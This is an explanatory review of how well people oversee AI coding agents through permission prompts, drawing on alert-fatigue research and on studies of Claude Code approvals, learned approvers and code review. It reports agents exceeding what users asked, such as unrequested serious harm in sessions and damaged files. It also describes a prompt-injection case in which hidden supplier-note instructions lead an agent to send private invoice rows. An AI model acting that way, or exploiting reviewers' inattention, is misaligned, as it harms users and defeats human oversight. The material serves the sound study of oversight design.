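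The other method, collaborative filtering, is familiar from film recommendations. It finds people who made similar choices and uses their answers to fill the gaps. The software represents each user and each request as a list of numbers, u and r, and calculates their dot product:

u · r = u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + … + uₖrₖ.

A high result means the user would probably grant the request. Wu and colleagues gave the language model the most reliable of these predictions as additional examples. A combined prediction may therefore depend partly on what strangers allowed, which might surprise a user who thinks the assistant has learned only from her.

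The combined predictor agreed with participants' own answers 85.1% of the time, only slightly more often than language-model prediction alone (84.4%) or collaborative filtering alone (83.3%). Data on the participant's past decisions made a larger difference. Accuracy rose from 66.9% with no past decisions to 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier queries.

The test data contained 5,244 decisions to allow access and 2,319 to deny it. A program that always allowed access would have been right 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the predictor was without any history. But it would have gotten every denial wrong, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of protection.

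### How often the predictor wrongly granted access

At full coverage, the predictor granted 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused (about 350) and refused 14.8% of the requests they had allowed (about 780). Wrongful grants therefore made up roughly three in ten errors, and about one in fourteen of the permissions it granted went against the participant's answer.

The assistant can recover from a wrongful refusal by asking the user for the data, but after a wrongful grant, an outside company may already have it.

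The errors also varied across users and types of service. The predictor made no wrongful grants for 37.2% of users, but for more than half it overrode over 10% of their refusals. Social apps had the highest rate of wrongful grants, at 23.3%. One participant was happy to share data with smart-home, travel and health services but usually refused social, financial and shopping ones. The predictor got only 49.0% of that person's answers right. Wu and colleagues think it generalized the person's approvals and refusals from each group of services to the other.

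Collaborative filtering could make matters worse for unusual users. When its recommendation was wrong, the language model still tended to follow it.

Accuracy rises to 94.4% if the predictor decides only when its stated confidence is high, but those cases cover just 25.9% of the data. Of 7,563 decisions, it would make about 1,960, get roughly 110 of those wrong, and leave some 5,600 to the user. That is still a useful reduction in questions. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better on its own most confident cases, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of the data, but it can't handle types of data it hasn't seen.

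### What participants wanted the software to decide

Most participants accepted some automatic enforcement, but far fewer wanted it as a general policy. In questions that involved only necessary data, 82.8% chose "always share" at least once, and 68.0% chose "never share" at least once. On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of the data and "never" for 10.7%. For the remaining 55.5%, they answered for the moment and asked the assistant to check again next time.

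The subject made a large difference. In entertainment, participants chose "always share" 55.6% of the time, but in finance only 22.2%.

Wu and colleagues trained and tested the predictor only on the "always" and "never" answers. That makes sense if the aim is to learn lasting preferences, and it avoids treating a one-time yes as permanent, which Hedwig does by learning from each decision. But the 85.1% figure therefore covers only cases where people had already chosen automation. The results don't show how well the predictor would do on the larger group of requests, where people wanted to keep deciding, or whether it could recognise those requests.

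Participants were more guarded when the assistant mistakenly included data that the task didn't need, as it did in a quarter of the permission questions. On those questions, the share of people who ever chose "always share" fell to 74.4%, and the share who ever chose "never share" rose to 78.8%. Some of the fall may reflect the smaller number of such questions, which gave people fewer chances to choose "always", but that can't explain the rise in "never".

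But when participants mistakenly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time, and only 3.0% of participants never shared more than necessary. A predictor that copied people's choices perfectly would also copy these mistakes. Wu and colleagues report that their later analyses used only necessary data. If that includes the tests of the predictor, they never checked how it handles an agent that asks for too much, which is when a user would most need it to refuse.

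### Stable enough to predict, but likely to change

Wu and colleagues found that people were fairly consistent within an area. About 85% of participants allowed everything or denied everything in entertainment and smart-home questions, but fewer than half did in shopping, finance and travel. This consistency makes prediction possible. The case for Hedwig puts more weight on preferences changing, since a developer whose preferences never changed could choose her settings once.

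Both can be true if preferences hold steady for weeks and then shift after a bad experience or a new project. Neither experiment could observe such a shift, because the data-sharing study took about 18 minutes per person and Hedwig's developers were synthetic. Wu and colleagues expect preferences to change, for example when a user stops trusting a company, and recommend that any real system let people revoke permissions and correct the predictor.

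Hedwig already has a control of this kind. A user can withdraw trust from one topic, such as APIs, with a single command. Every later API change then requires a check-in, however many she approved before, and the rest of what Hedwig has learned stays in place. But she must first notice that she has changed her mind or that Hedwig has inferred her preferences incorrectly, and by then the relevant changes may appear only in the end-of-session summary.

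## What medicine, browsers and security screening show about repeated alerts

Saved rules and learned approvers both treat an approval as evidence of what the user wants, but that evidence is much weaker if the user didn't read the prompt. Hospitals, browser makers and airports have long had to ask the same people the same kind of question repeatedly, and researchers have measured how well those people keep paying attention.

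People ignore alerts for several reasons, which researchers often group together as alert fatigue. One is habituation, which means people respond less to something they see repeatedly, so the hundredth identical-looking box gets less attention than the first, whatever its text. Another is overload, which means a person has more alerts, or more other work, than she has the time and concentration to handle. She may also have reasonably concluded that most of the alerts don't matter.

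These causes call for different remedies. A habituated user will probably pay more attention after a break or when the alert looks different. An overloaded user needs fewer alerts or less other work. These changes would do little for a user who ignores alerts because they are nearly always false alarms. Designers would have to make the alert appear mainly when something is wrong.

### What it costs to read every prompt

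Suppose that one permission prompt in 500 asks for a harmful action, and that the developer needs ten seconds to read a prompt properly. If she recognises every harmful action she reads about,

reading time per harmful action found = 10 seconds ÷ (1/500) = 5,000 seconds,

or about 83 minutes. With 100 prompts a day, she would spend nearly 17 minutes a day reading and find one harmful action a week, on average.

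Whether the 83 minutes of reading are worthwhile depends on the harm they prevent. They are well spent if they stop the agent from sending customer records to a stranger, but not if they only save a file that she could restore in two minutes. Both requests arrive in the same kind of prompt, so she can't tell which one is serious without reading them all.

She also doesn't know the true rate. If harmful requests arrive at random and average one in 500, the chance of seeing none in 500 prompts is (499/500)⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%. More than a third of users who read all 500 carefully would find nothing, and many of them would sensibly start reading less.

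If the software could narrow the 500 prompts to 25 that still included the harmful one, reading them would take just over four minutes.

### Doctors override most drug alerts, often with good reason

Many hospitals use prescribing software that warns doctors about problems such as drug interactions and allergies. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Doctors overrode fewer of the serious overdose warnings, about a quarter.

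Override rates don't seem to have improved since. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts, and cites other recent studies with rates of 91% to 96%.

A high override rate doesn't show that doctors are careless, because the alerts may be wrong. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) therefore set out to review both how often doctors overrode alerts and whether the overrides were appropriate, in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. In the older literature, van der Sijs and colleagues found two studies that had checked the alerts themselves. False alarms made up 36.5% of the alerts in one and 39% in the other. In one study, expert reviewers agreed with the doctor in 95.6% of cases where the doctor had overridden a valid alert.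 The doctor might have known, for instance, that the patient had tolerated the drug combination before, or that there was no good alternative.

Another study in the review, on drug doses for patients with kidney problems, is less reassuring. Doctors overrode 68% of all the alerts and 48% of the valid ones. If 39 of every 100 alerts were false, the higher of the two figures, then doctors overrode about 29 of the 61 valid alerts. The other 39 of their 68 overrides are enough to account for every false alert. The doctors were evidently distinguishing valid alerts from false ones, at least roughly, but they still overrode about half of the valid ones.

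Three studies found that adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides. Two of them also assessed whether the events were preventable. One judged that 0.8% of overrides led to a preventable event, and the other found no preventable events. This fits the view that doctors mostly override alerts that should be overridden. But with thousands of alerts a year, even 0.8% is a lot of patients, and 22% of general practitioners in one survey admitted overriding drug-interaction alerts without checking them.

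Doctors respond differently to alerts that tell them something new. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert that appears only when a doctor prescribes certain painkillers to a patient whose genes affect how the body breaks them down. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. Acceptance was 60% in both 2020 and 2024, with no lasting decline over the five years.

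In the same data, doctors accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before. The published counts imply that they accepted 96% (912 of 949) for the remaining patients. Habituation can't easily explain a gap that large, since the alert was the same. A doctor whose patient has already taken the drug without trouble has a reason to think the warning doesn't apply.

### More reminders, fewer accepted

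*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct attempt to separate two possible causes of alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, and the other is desensitization, the paper's term for the gradual loss of response to a familiar alert. The study analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, with about 1.27 million clinical reminders, such as a prompt to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts.

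Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats (the same reminder for the same patient in the same year) was associated with a 10% lower rate. If the first pattern held, three more reminders per visit would reduce acceptance by about two thirds (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

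If people become desensitized to repeated alerts, a new reminder should work best at first and then become less effective. Ancker and colleagues could track six new reminders long enough to test this, and the response peaked early and then dropped for only one. That reminder was for flu vaccine, and later in the season, more patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, which could explain the drop. But six is a small sample, and in an earlier study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

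Ancker and colleagues interpret their results as evidence for overload, but the results fit the reasonable-inference explanation at least as well. They counted repeats because repeats are probably uninformative, and a clinician who dismisses a reminder she answered last month may have time to read it. Overload alone also doesn't easily explain their finding that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. The researchers suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients explains this.

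The direction of causation is also uncertain. When a clinician ignores a vaccine reminder, the record still shows the vaccine as not given, so the reminder may well come back at the next visit. Ignoring reminders would then increase both their number and the share that are repeats. No one checked which overrides were mistakes, so the study can't show how much they harmed patients.

There is better evidence that volume matters on its own. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomized trial of public health messages in which each additional message per week lowered recipients' odds of remembering the content by 41%. They also cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell modestly, from 93% to 86%, after the hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts.

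In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician said the hospital's alerts were so unhelpful that staff didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there". Agent users who have stopped expecting anything from permission prompts might also report no fatigue, and a product team could mistake this for satisfaction.

### Habituation in the brain and on the phone

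Computer security researchers have concentrated on habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging to measure brain activity while people looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure to a warning and kept falling after that. In a related study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that people also habituated to images of ordinary software, though the effect was stronger for warnings. They concluded that habituation is a natural result of how the brain works, not a sign of laziness.

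These scans measure how people look at warnings, but a person may recognise a familiar warning with less visual effort and still make a good decision about it. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) therefore also includes a field experiment that measured decisions. For three weeks, students chose three apps each weekday from an unfamiliar app store, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students never to install an app that requested any of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting photos or charging purchases to a credit card, and made them pass a quiz on those four.

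At the start, participants refused 87% of the dangerous apps. Among those who always saw the same warning design, the rate had fallen to 55% after three weeks.

A low rate of danger is unlikely to explain this decline, because 2,695 of the 7,248 warnings, more than a third, listed a dangerous permission. But the apps were safe, so a student who installed one against instructions and suffered no harm had some reason to worry less about the next. A second group saw warnings that changed their appearance, had the same harmless experience with the apps, and still refused 76% at the end. The 21-point gap between the groups is good evidence that familiarity with the design causes some of the decline. The 11-point fall in the second group could have any of the three causes.

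In the study's model, the odds of refusing a dangerous app roughly doubled after a day or more without a warning, although this estimate is imprecise. Refusals still declined overall, even though participants saw fewer than five warnings per weekday. Claude Code users may see dozens or hundreds of prompts.

Vance and colleagues summarize earlier work in which people repeatedly clicked through a dialog box. When its message changed, only 14% noticed at once. In another experiment, people remembered how they had answered earlier security warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk or the context had changed. In effect, they were applying their own allow rule. Vance has also argued in a conference talk that frequent everyday notifications probably weaken people's response to rare security messages. If so, an agent's harmless prompts could reduce attention to warnings from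 other programs.

Wording and layout can also affect whether people consent. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests, and buttons that made clear the choice was voluntary, reduced the share who consented. The researchers had expected politeness to increase consent, as it does in social psychology experiments. They suggest that years of compulsory licence agreements have trained people to accept anything that looks like one, so a dialog that looks less like one makes some people stop and decide.

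If users approve the same request more often in one layout than in another, some of those approvals reflect the layout, and any system that learns from consent can infer little from them about what the user wants.

### Browser warnings that people heed

The case against warnings is weaker than it once was. Laboratory studies from the 2000s suggested that people click through almost any warning, but many participants felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) instead measured what people did in ordinary browsing. It counted responses to 25.4 million Firefox and Chrome warnings in May and June 2013, using data from users who had agreed to share statistics.

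| Type of warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most people turned back. The warnings filled the page and discouraged the user from continuing, which made them far more forceful than a routine request for approval.

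Accuracy probably matters as much as design. Nearly all the warnings about harmful software and fake sites were correct, but identity warnings often came from honest websites that were badly configured. One earlier study had found such false warnings on a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites. People were far more willing to ignore identity warnings, as one would expect if they were judging from experience.

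Design also affects whether people heed a warning, though. Google later redesigned Chrome's identity warning, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

Akhawe and Felt also found signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through the most common identity error faster and more often than the others. About half of the people who continued past it did so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the rarer expired-certificate error. Across all identity warnings, people who continued usually decided faster than people who left.

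Requiring extra clicks did little to stop people from bypassing warnings. Firefox users had to click three times to get past an identity warning, but about 85% of those who reached the final dialog confirmed. Few people looked for more information, with Chrome users clicking "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of identity warnings. Heeding a warning therefore doesn't prove that the user understood it, since some people may turn back automatically when they see a red page, just as others automatically click through a grey one.

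The browsers' rates differ partly because Firefox by default saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked every time. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. In Firefox she sees two warnings and continues past one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome she sees ten and continues past nine, a rate of 90%, even though her behavior is the same.

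Approval rates for AI agents have the same flaw. If the developer approves 97 of 100 prompts and 30 of those approvals are for `npm test`, a saved rule for that command leaves 67 approvals out of 70 prompts, or 96%. Her approval rate falls even though her judgement hasn't changed, so comparing rates between products, or before and after a new default, can mislead.

Firefox's dialog had a box, ticked by default, for storing the exception permanently. Users unticked it 21.3% of the times the dialog opened. Since people rarely change a default, this suggests that a fair number of them wanted to allow something once but not permanently.

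### Why searchers miss rare targets

Even a person who looks at every item may miss the harmful one because it is rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and later experiments have reproduced it with letters, road hazards, X-rayed bags and medical images.

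When targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects in each image, decide more quickly that nothing is there, and need stronger evidence before reporting a target, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They therefore also raise fewer false alarms. Some misses happen because searchers press "absent" out of habit. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. As the title indicates, they attributed most of the missed rare targets to wandering attention.

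Professional training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, so the researchers could compare error rates on identical images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites work showing that trained radiologists and US airport screeners are susceptible to this effect.

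The effect has also proved hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one attempt, which mixed in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection, and it also produced more false alarms. Since slowing people's responses didn't increase detection, greying out an agent's "approve" button for a few seconds may not help either.

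Detection may fall much further when targets are very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

The developer's assumed rate of one harmful prompt in 500, or 0.2%, is close to that lower range. The earlier estimate of 83 minutes assumed that she caught every harmful action she read about. If she caught 70%, like the radiologists at work, she would have to read for about two hours to find each one. If she caught 27%, it would take more than five hours. Careful reading is less worthwhile when harmful actions are rare, because there are fewer to find and people miss a larger share of them.

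### How agent prompts differ

Habituation should carry over to agent prompts with little change. The prompts look alike, arrive often, and usually differ only in a line or two of text, and people failed to notice a changed dialog under the same conditions. The low-prevalence effect is less certain to carry over. Searching a cluttered X-ray is different from reading a short command, and a dangerous command may be obvious to someone who does read it. But screeners are paid to search, while the prompt interrupts a developer who is trying to fix a bug.

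Drug alerts and browser warnings appear when software detects a particular problem, but most agent prompts appear because of the type of action, whether or not anything looks wrong. For example, `npm test` triggers a prompt in Manual mode because it is a shell command that no rule allows. Reviewing these prompts is therefore more like screening luggage than responding to an alarm, and the high rates at which people heed browser warnings are weak evidence of how they will treat agent prompts.

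Doctors also tend to know things that the alert doesn't take into account, such as how the patient did on the drug last year, which is a large part of why reviewers so often agreed with their overrides. A developer, by contrast, may have less information than the agent she is overseeing. The agent has just read the files and written the command, while she may be seeing it for the first time. Her approval is based on less knowledge than a doctor's override, so the reassuring 95.6% shouldn't be carried over to agents.

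Medicine has started to consider its own version of the learned approver. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, lists software that learns how each prescriber responds to alerts and suppresses them accordingly, though it reports that this has been shown to be feasible only at single sites. Such software would record the same override whether the doctor knew the drug was safe for this patient or was too busy to check. A hospital can have experts review the charts to distinguish the two cases. Hedwig adjusts its weights after each of the developer's approvals without any such check.

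## How carefully people review an AI agent's requests

The research on drug alerts, browser warnings and luggage screening suggests that people will often approve an agent's requests without reading them. Direct evidence about agents now comes from an experiment with planted commands, from product records and from surveys of developers. Much of it suggests that review is weak, but some of the most quoted numbers are less informative about attention than they seem.

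### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026, in the article announcing that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

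Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only the testers or only the reviewer stopped. The remaining numbers can be calculated from the totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
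| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

These testers rarely caught dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed. They refused only about 5% of those, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. If every command had needed approval from both, 943 would have been stopped instead of the 937 that the reviewer stopped alone.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat.

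Habituation would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who click quickly may get through more prompts, so the group with 50 or more may contain more of them. That group would then refuse the command less often even if nobody's attention had faded. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how it chose when to show the command.

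### Limits of the experiment

No real codebase was at stake, and a developer might approve a deletion in a disposable test environment that she would refuse on her own computer. Knowing about the evaluation might have made testers more careful, but they could also have assumed that the vendor was judging their speed or their code. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in an article that argued for using it. The article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't check whether they resembled the ones Anthropic had designed the automated reviewer to catch. It also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused or how many harmless actions the automated reviewer blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had separately measured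 false alarms on its employees' own work and found few.

The experiment compares auto mode with how people ordinarily respond to approval requests, which may be much worse than careful review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, acknowledged that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. It advised against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who writes often about the security of coding agents, accepted the main conclusion but pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

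The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for these problems to explain fully. But 13.6% isn't a general estimate of how often people catch harmful requests, because other experiments have found much higher rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, for instance, participants who approved actions one at a time refused about 60% of the agent's overreach.

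### When reviewing is the whole job

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

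Participants who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action approved 66 of 120 harmful requests (55.0%) and 110 of 120 harmless ones (91.7%). They caught 45% of the harmful requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. Reviewing was their only task, and harmful requests were as common as harmless ones. People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, so a developer who sees one harmful request in several hundred would probably do worse.

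Another group saw the user's original instruction, the exact action and a statement of its consequence, linked to the steps that led to it. They approved only 24.2% of the harmful requests. But they also approved fewer harmless ones (85.8%), and their median decision took 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3.

A third group got the same facts as a plain log in time order and approved 32.5% of the harmful requests. The difference between the log and the linked statement could easily be due to chance. The results better support the conclusion that people caught more harmful requests when they had more information, though they also spent more time.

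Some bad approvals happen because the prompt leaves out what the user needs to know, even if the user reads it carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the user saw a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. The paper's example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains, so a developer can't tell from the prompt what she is allowing.

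### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. Anthropic says a rate this high suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

That second point matters more than it might seem. Let h be the share of prompts that ask for something harmful, c the share of those that the user refuses (her catch rate), and f the share of harmless prompts that she refuses. Then

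approval rate = 1 − [hc + (1 − h)f].

The following table uses the earlier assumption that one prompt in 500 is harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | 3% | 3% | 97.0% |
| Performs like Hossain and colleagues' group with the conventional prompt | 45% | 8.3% | 91.6% |

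The approval rates of a perfect reviewer and a reviewer who never reads anything differ by only 0.2 percentage points, and both are higher than real users' rate. A reviewer who refuses at random, regardless of the prompt's content, matches real users' rate exactly.

Under this assumption, most of the 3% that users refuse can't be harmful commands. Users presumably also refuse actions that are merely unwanted, such as when the agent has misunderstood the task. If users would reject one request in ten after reading it, a 97% approval rate would mean that they missed at least seven in ten of those requests. We can therefore infer inattention from the approval rate only if we know how many requests deserved a refusal, and Anthropic hasn't published that number.

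The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is equally ambiguous. Refusals fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%, perhaps because users became less attentive or because newer models made fewer bad requests. The two figures may also cover different groups of users. More saved allow rules probably don't explain the rise, since they tend to lower the approval rate, as the rule for `npm test` did.

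Claude Code users are far more willing to reject plans than other requests, turning down 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. This shows that users don't approve everything, and it is probably better evidence that they pay attention than the approval rate for other requests is that they don't. A plan appears at a natural pause and describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user can judge.

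Still, users might reject far more plans than prompts even if they read both with equal care, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure the difference in attention. Rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a better one before the agent has done any work. People also have preferences about how to build a feature that they don't have about whether to run its tests.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's article also includes a comparison from real work, which partly addresses the objection that the testers had nothing to lose. In May and June 2026, Anthropic took Claude Code sessions flagged by its safety systems, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the worst harm in each session from 0 to 10 and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

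Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. So some serious harm got past approval prompts when real data was at stake.

The comparison between the two modes is less certain because users chose their own mode. Developers may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the rate of harm in that mode however carefully they reviewed requests. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more minor problems in auto mode, the share of serious problems in that mode would fall even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

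### Approving more of an agent's code

Code review gives a longer record of how people respond to agents. On the hosting service GitHub, a proposed change to a project is called a pull request. A reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or only comment, and can attach comments to particular lines. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents. Their 11,429 reviews span 207 days in 2025.

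The researchers divided each person's reviews into ten groups, from when the reviewer had the least experience to when they had the most. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, though not steadily. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

A simpler comparison between the first and second half of each person's reviews shows a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and didn't change for the rest.

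The same community of reviewers did not become more lenient towards human code. In January 2025, they approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for people's pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents'. The change in approval was also more closely related to each person's experience with agents than to the date, and agents' pull requests hadn't become smaller.

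Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Reviewers had learned from good results that agents' code deserved more trust.
- A growing backlog pushed them towards approval. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in the queue.
- Reviewers had become habituated and were inspecting less.

The researchers favour habituation over rational trust as the explanation, mainly because approvals rose as comments fell. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points left about half a comment less per review, while those with stable approval rates commented about as much as before. The researchers think a reviewer who had rationally come to trust agents would approve more but keep inspecting as closely.

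This argument is weaker than it looks because a comment usually records a problem the reviewer found, not the effort spent looking for it. If agents' code improved, an equally careful reviewer would find fewer problems, write fewer comments and approve more often. Agents did receive updates during 2025, and the dataset doesn't measure code quality. Even a reviewer who inspects less may be acting sensibly if earlier inspections kept finding no problems.

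A follow-up by Yu, Liu and Zhang, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (September 2026), makes the case for habituation less clear. They reanalysed the same reviews, so the study isn't an independent replication. They confirmed the rise in approval, from 30.5% to 36.6% when each reviewer counts equally, but described the effect as small. They also tested whether comments became less informative, using four measures: variety of vocabulary, unpredictability of wording, references to specific code, and whether the comment asked for something. None of these measures declined steadily with experience.

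The average comment also stayed at about 17 or 18 words. Together, the papers suggest that experienced reviewers wrote fewer comments, but each was about as long and specific as before. They may have found fewer problems, or they may have skipped some of the code and read the rest properly.

The follow-up found that individual reviewers' writing changed over time, but in different directions for different people. Approval rates tended to change before references to specific code did, so a team that watched for fatigue in the language of its reviews would probably notice it too late.

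Meanwhile, projects may have become stricter about having agents' work reviewed at all. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests without any review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the figure of about 14% for human code. Individual reviewers can still become more lenient even as more of the code gets reviewed.

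Even the most experienced group in *Habituation at the Gate* approved well under half of the changes they reviewed. These reviewers could spend hours examining a finished change. A permission prompt interrupts other work and concerns an action that hasn't happened yet, so it seems likely to get less scrutiny.

### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 survey respondents who were asked about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

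People also said they save their effort for requests that matter, with 76.6% checking more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% doing so when a request is unexpected.

The interviews show how attention fades. One participant had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another found that reviewing defeated the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. But one participant had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

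When asked about attention in general, 70.1% of respondents (75 people) said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 51 said they read requests carefully. At least 24 people therefore consider themselves attentive without claiming to read carefully. They may mean that they watch for anything unusual, which is reasonable if unusual requests are easy to spot at a glance.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. Nearly two thirds (64%) often did so for at least one type. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely to often approve at least one type without close review (61%,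 compared with 67% of the others).

Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve requests without close review than those who weren't (70% versus 43%). The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. This suggests that warning developers about incidents won't by itself make them read prompts, though it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. The researchers also caution that approving familiar or low-risk actions without close review can be sensible.

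### Feeling careful and catching the problem

The self-reports are more encouraging than the results of Anthropic's experiment. If 47.7% of the testers had read every prompt carefully, and nobody else had caught anything, the careful readers would still have missed more than 70% of the dangerous commands. The comparison is rough because the testers and survey respondents are different people in different settings. But at least one of these must be true: the testers read less carefully than survey respondents say they do, careful reading often isn't enough, or people overestimate how carefully they read.

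Developers also have to notice that a request is risky before they can check it more closely. Someone who has stopped reading prompts may sincerely intend to check dangerous requests, such as deletions, and not realise that one has appeared.

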